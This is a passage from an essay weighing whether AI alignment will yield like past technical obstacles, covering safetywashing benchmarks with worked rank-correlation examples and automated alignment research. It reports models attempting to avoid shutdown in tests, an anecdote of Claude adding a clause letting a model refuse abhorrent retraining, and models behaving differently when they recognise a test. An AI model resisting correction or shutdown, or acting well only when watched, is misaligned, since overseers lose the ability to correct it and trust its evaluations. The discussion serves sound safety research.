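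Language models don't obviously add up points like this, and their attempts to avoid shutdown in tests seem to have come largely from fiction about AI. Leike reports that Anthropic's models have almost stopped making such attempts since Sonnet 4.5. A model can still fail to cooperate in less obvious ways. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to help write training documents that would make a model accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude added a clause allowing a model to decline changes it finds abhorrent. After training, the model adopted the other unusual beliefs Lundqvist was trying to instil, but it still never consented to objectionable retraining.

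This is one person's anecdote, and the cause may be mundane. Claude said it had probably copied a common formula. There is also a case for the clause, since a model that accepts every correction would accept one from a thief. That is part of why corrigibility is hard to classify. Developers disagree about how much of it they want, and engineering cannot settle that disagreement.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

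If a safety problem shrinks as models become more capable, companies can expect ordinary progress to remove it. Richard Ren and colleagues tested for this pattern in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave each of many models a single capability score based on its results on standard tests, then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety benchmarks.

A rank correlation shows how this works. If d is the difference between a model's two rankings and n is the number of models, the correlation is

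1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

If five models are ranked 1 to 5 for ability and a truthfulness test ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, the squared differences in rank add up to 2, and the test's correlation with ability is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If a test of resistance to flattery ranks the same models 5, 4, 3, 1, 2, the squared differences add up to 38, and the correlation is −0.9.

Around half of the benchmarks turned out to follow general ability closely:

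| As models became more capable | Areas |
|---|---|
| Safety scores mostly rose | Alignment, scalable oversight, truthfulness, resistance to fixed attacks |
| Safety scores changed relatively little | Bias, knowing how likely one is to be right, resistance to attacks that adapt |
| Safety scores mostly fell | Flattering users, knowledge useful for weapons |

Ren and colleagues warned that a company could therefore train a more capable model, see its safety scores rise, and present this as safety research, a practice they called safetywashing. A high correlation may also mean that the benchmark measures the wrong thing. Scores on a truthfulness test that actually measures knowledge will rise with scale, while the model's tendency to lie stays the same.

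The models in that study are several generations old, but newer evidence also varies by problem. Barak wrote in 2026 that more capable models were also more aligned on several measures, but that attacks, dishonesty and reward hacking remained unsolved. Anthropic's figures for prompt injection fit the 2024 result for adaptive attacks, since one of its most capable models resisted prompt injection much less well than a cheaper one. Written reasoning has become harder to monitor as models have become more capable.

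The Trend test is therefore hard to interpret when a company's newest model scores best. That model has usually had both more computing power and more safety training, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed. The difference matters for forecasts because scaling is likely to continue regardless, while safety training depends on companies choosing to do it. Greenblatt thinks the risk from misalignment depends heavily on effort, and has written that political will and serious investment could bring it down to 7%.

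Barak expects progress to come from many rounds of experiments on turning more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience, rather than from one clever idea. Ren and colleagues went further and called alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" that measurement should replace. Hubinger and Soares worry about situations that no current benchmark covers, so researchers who relied only on benchmarks could not tell whether this worry is justified.

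### Where the historical comparison fails

People could try again when they failed to overcome the historical obstacles. Cyc fell short of its builders' hopes for 40 years without hurting anyone, and researchers could train a new network after each failure. The tests also don't predict when an obstacle will be overcome, even one marked "goes" in a table. Training networks with several layers went from hopeless to routine, but it took decades. If alignment needs a similar idea, researchers have to find it before the systems that require it arrive.

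Most of the historical obstacles also did not change in response to being studied, as photographs did not change to avoid recognition. The clearest exception was the attacker who looks for a way around each defence, and that obstacle persisted. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it. Leike thinks the effect on Anthropic's audits has been fairly small. When his team removed training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, the model behaved better. If it had only been pretending to behave well, it should have behaved worse. This result is reassuring about Opus 4.5, but that model is now a year old.

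The last difference could make alignment easier than the history suggests, because capable AI can do some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small scale and kept what improved the scores. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods also worked on models more than four times as large. Giving the agents human ideas to start from made no difference.

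The result is impressive, though eight hours is a short time for research. It also fits the Checking test, because Chen and colleagues chose failures that have public benchmarks and left out tasks such as scalable oversight, where a person might not notice the agents' mistakes.

Soares argued in 2023 that AI would speed up work on capabilities long before it could help much with alignment, because understanding a system well enough to steer it also shows how to make it more powerful. A commenter replied that the Wright brothers solved steering only once they had a glider good enough to practise on. Both could be right, since better systems make alignment research possible but also shorten the time available for it.

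Hubinger supports automating alignment research but gives several reasons for people to keep working on the hard parts themselves. The automated researcher has to be trustworthy first, which may require solving some of the same problems. People who have not studied those problems will be poor judges of its answers, and a race between companies might leave the automated researcher too little time.

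A reader of Leike's post raised a further difficulty. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. If three independent reviewers each miss 10% of errors, all three will miss only

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

of them. Three copies of the same model may miss the same errors, in which case the second and third reviews add nothing and the figure stays at 10%. Using models from different companies would help, though less than it seems to, because those models learned from much of the same text.
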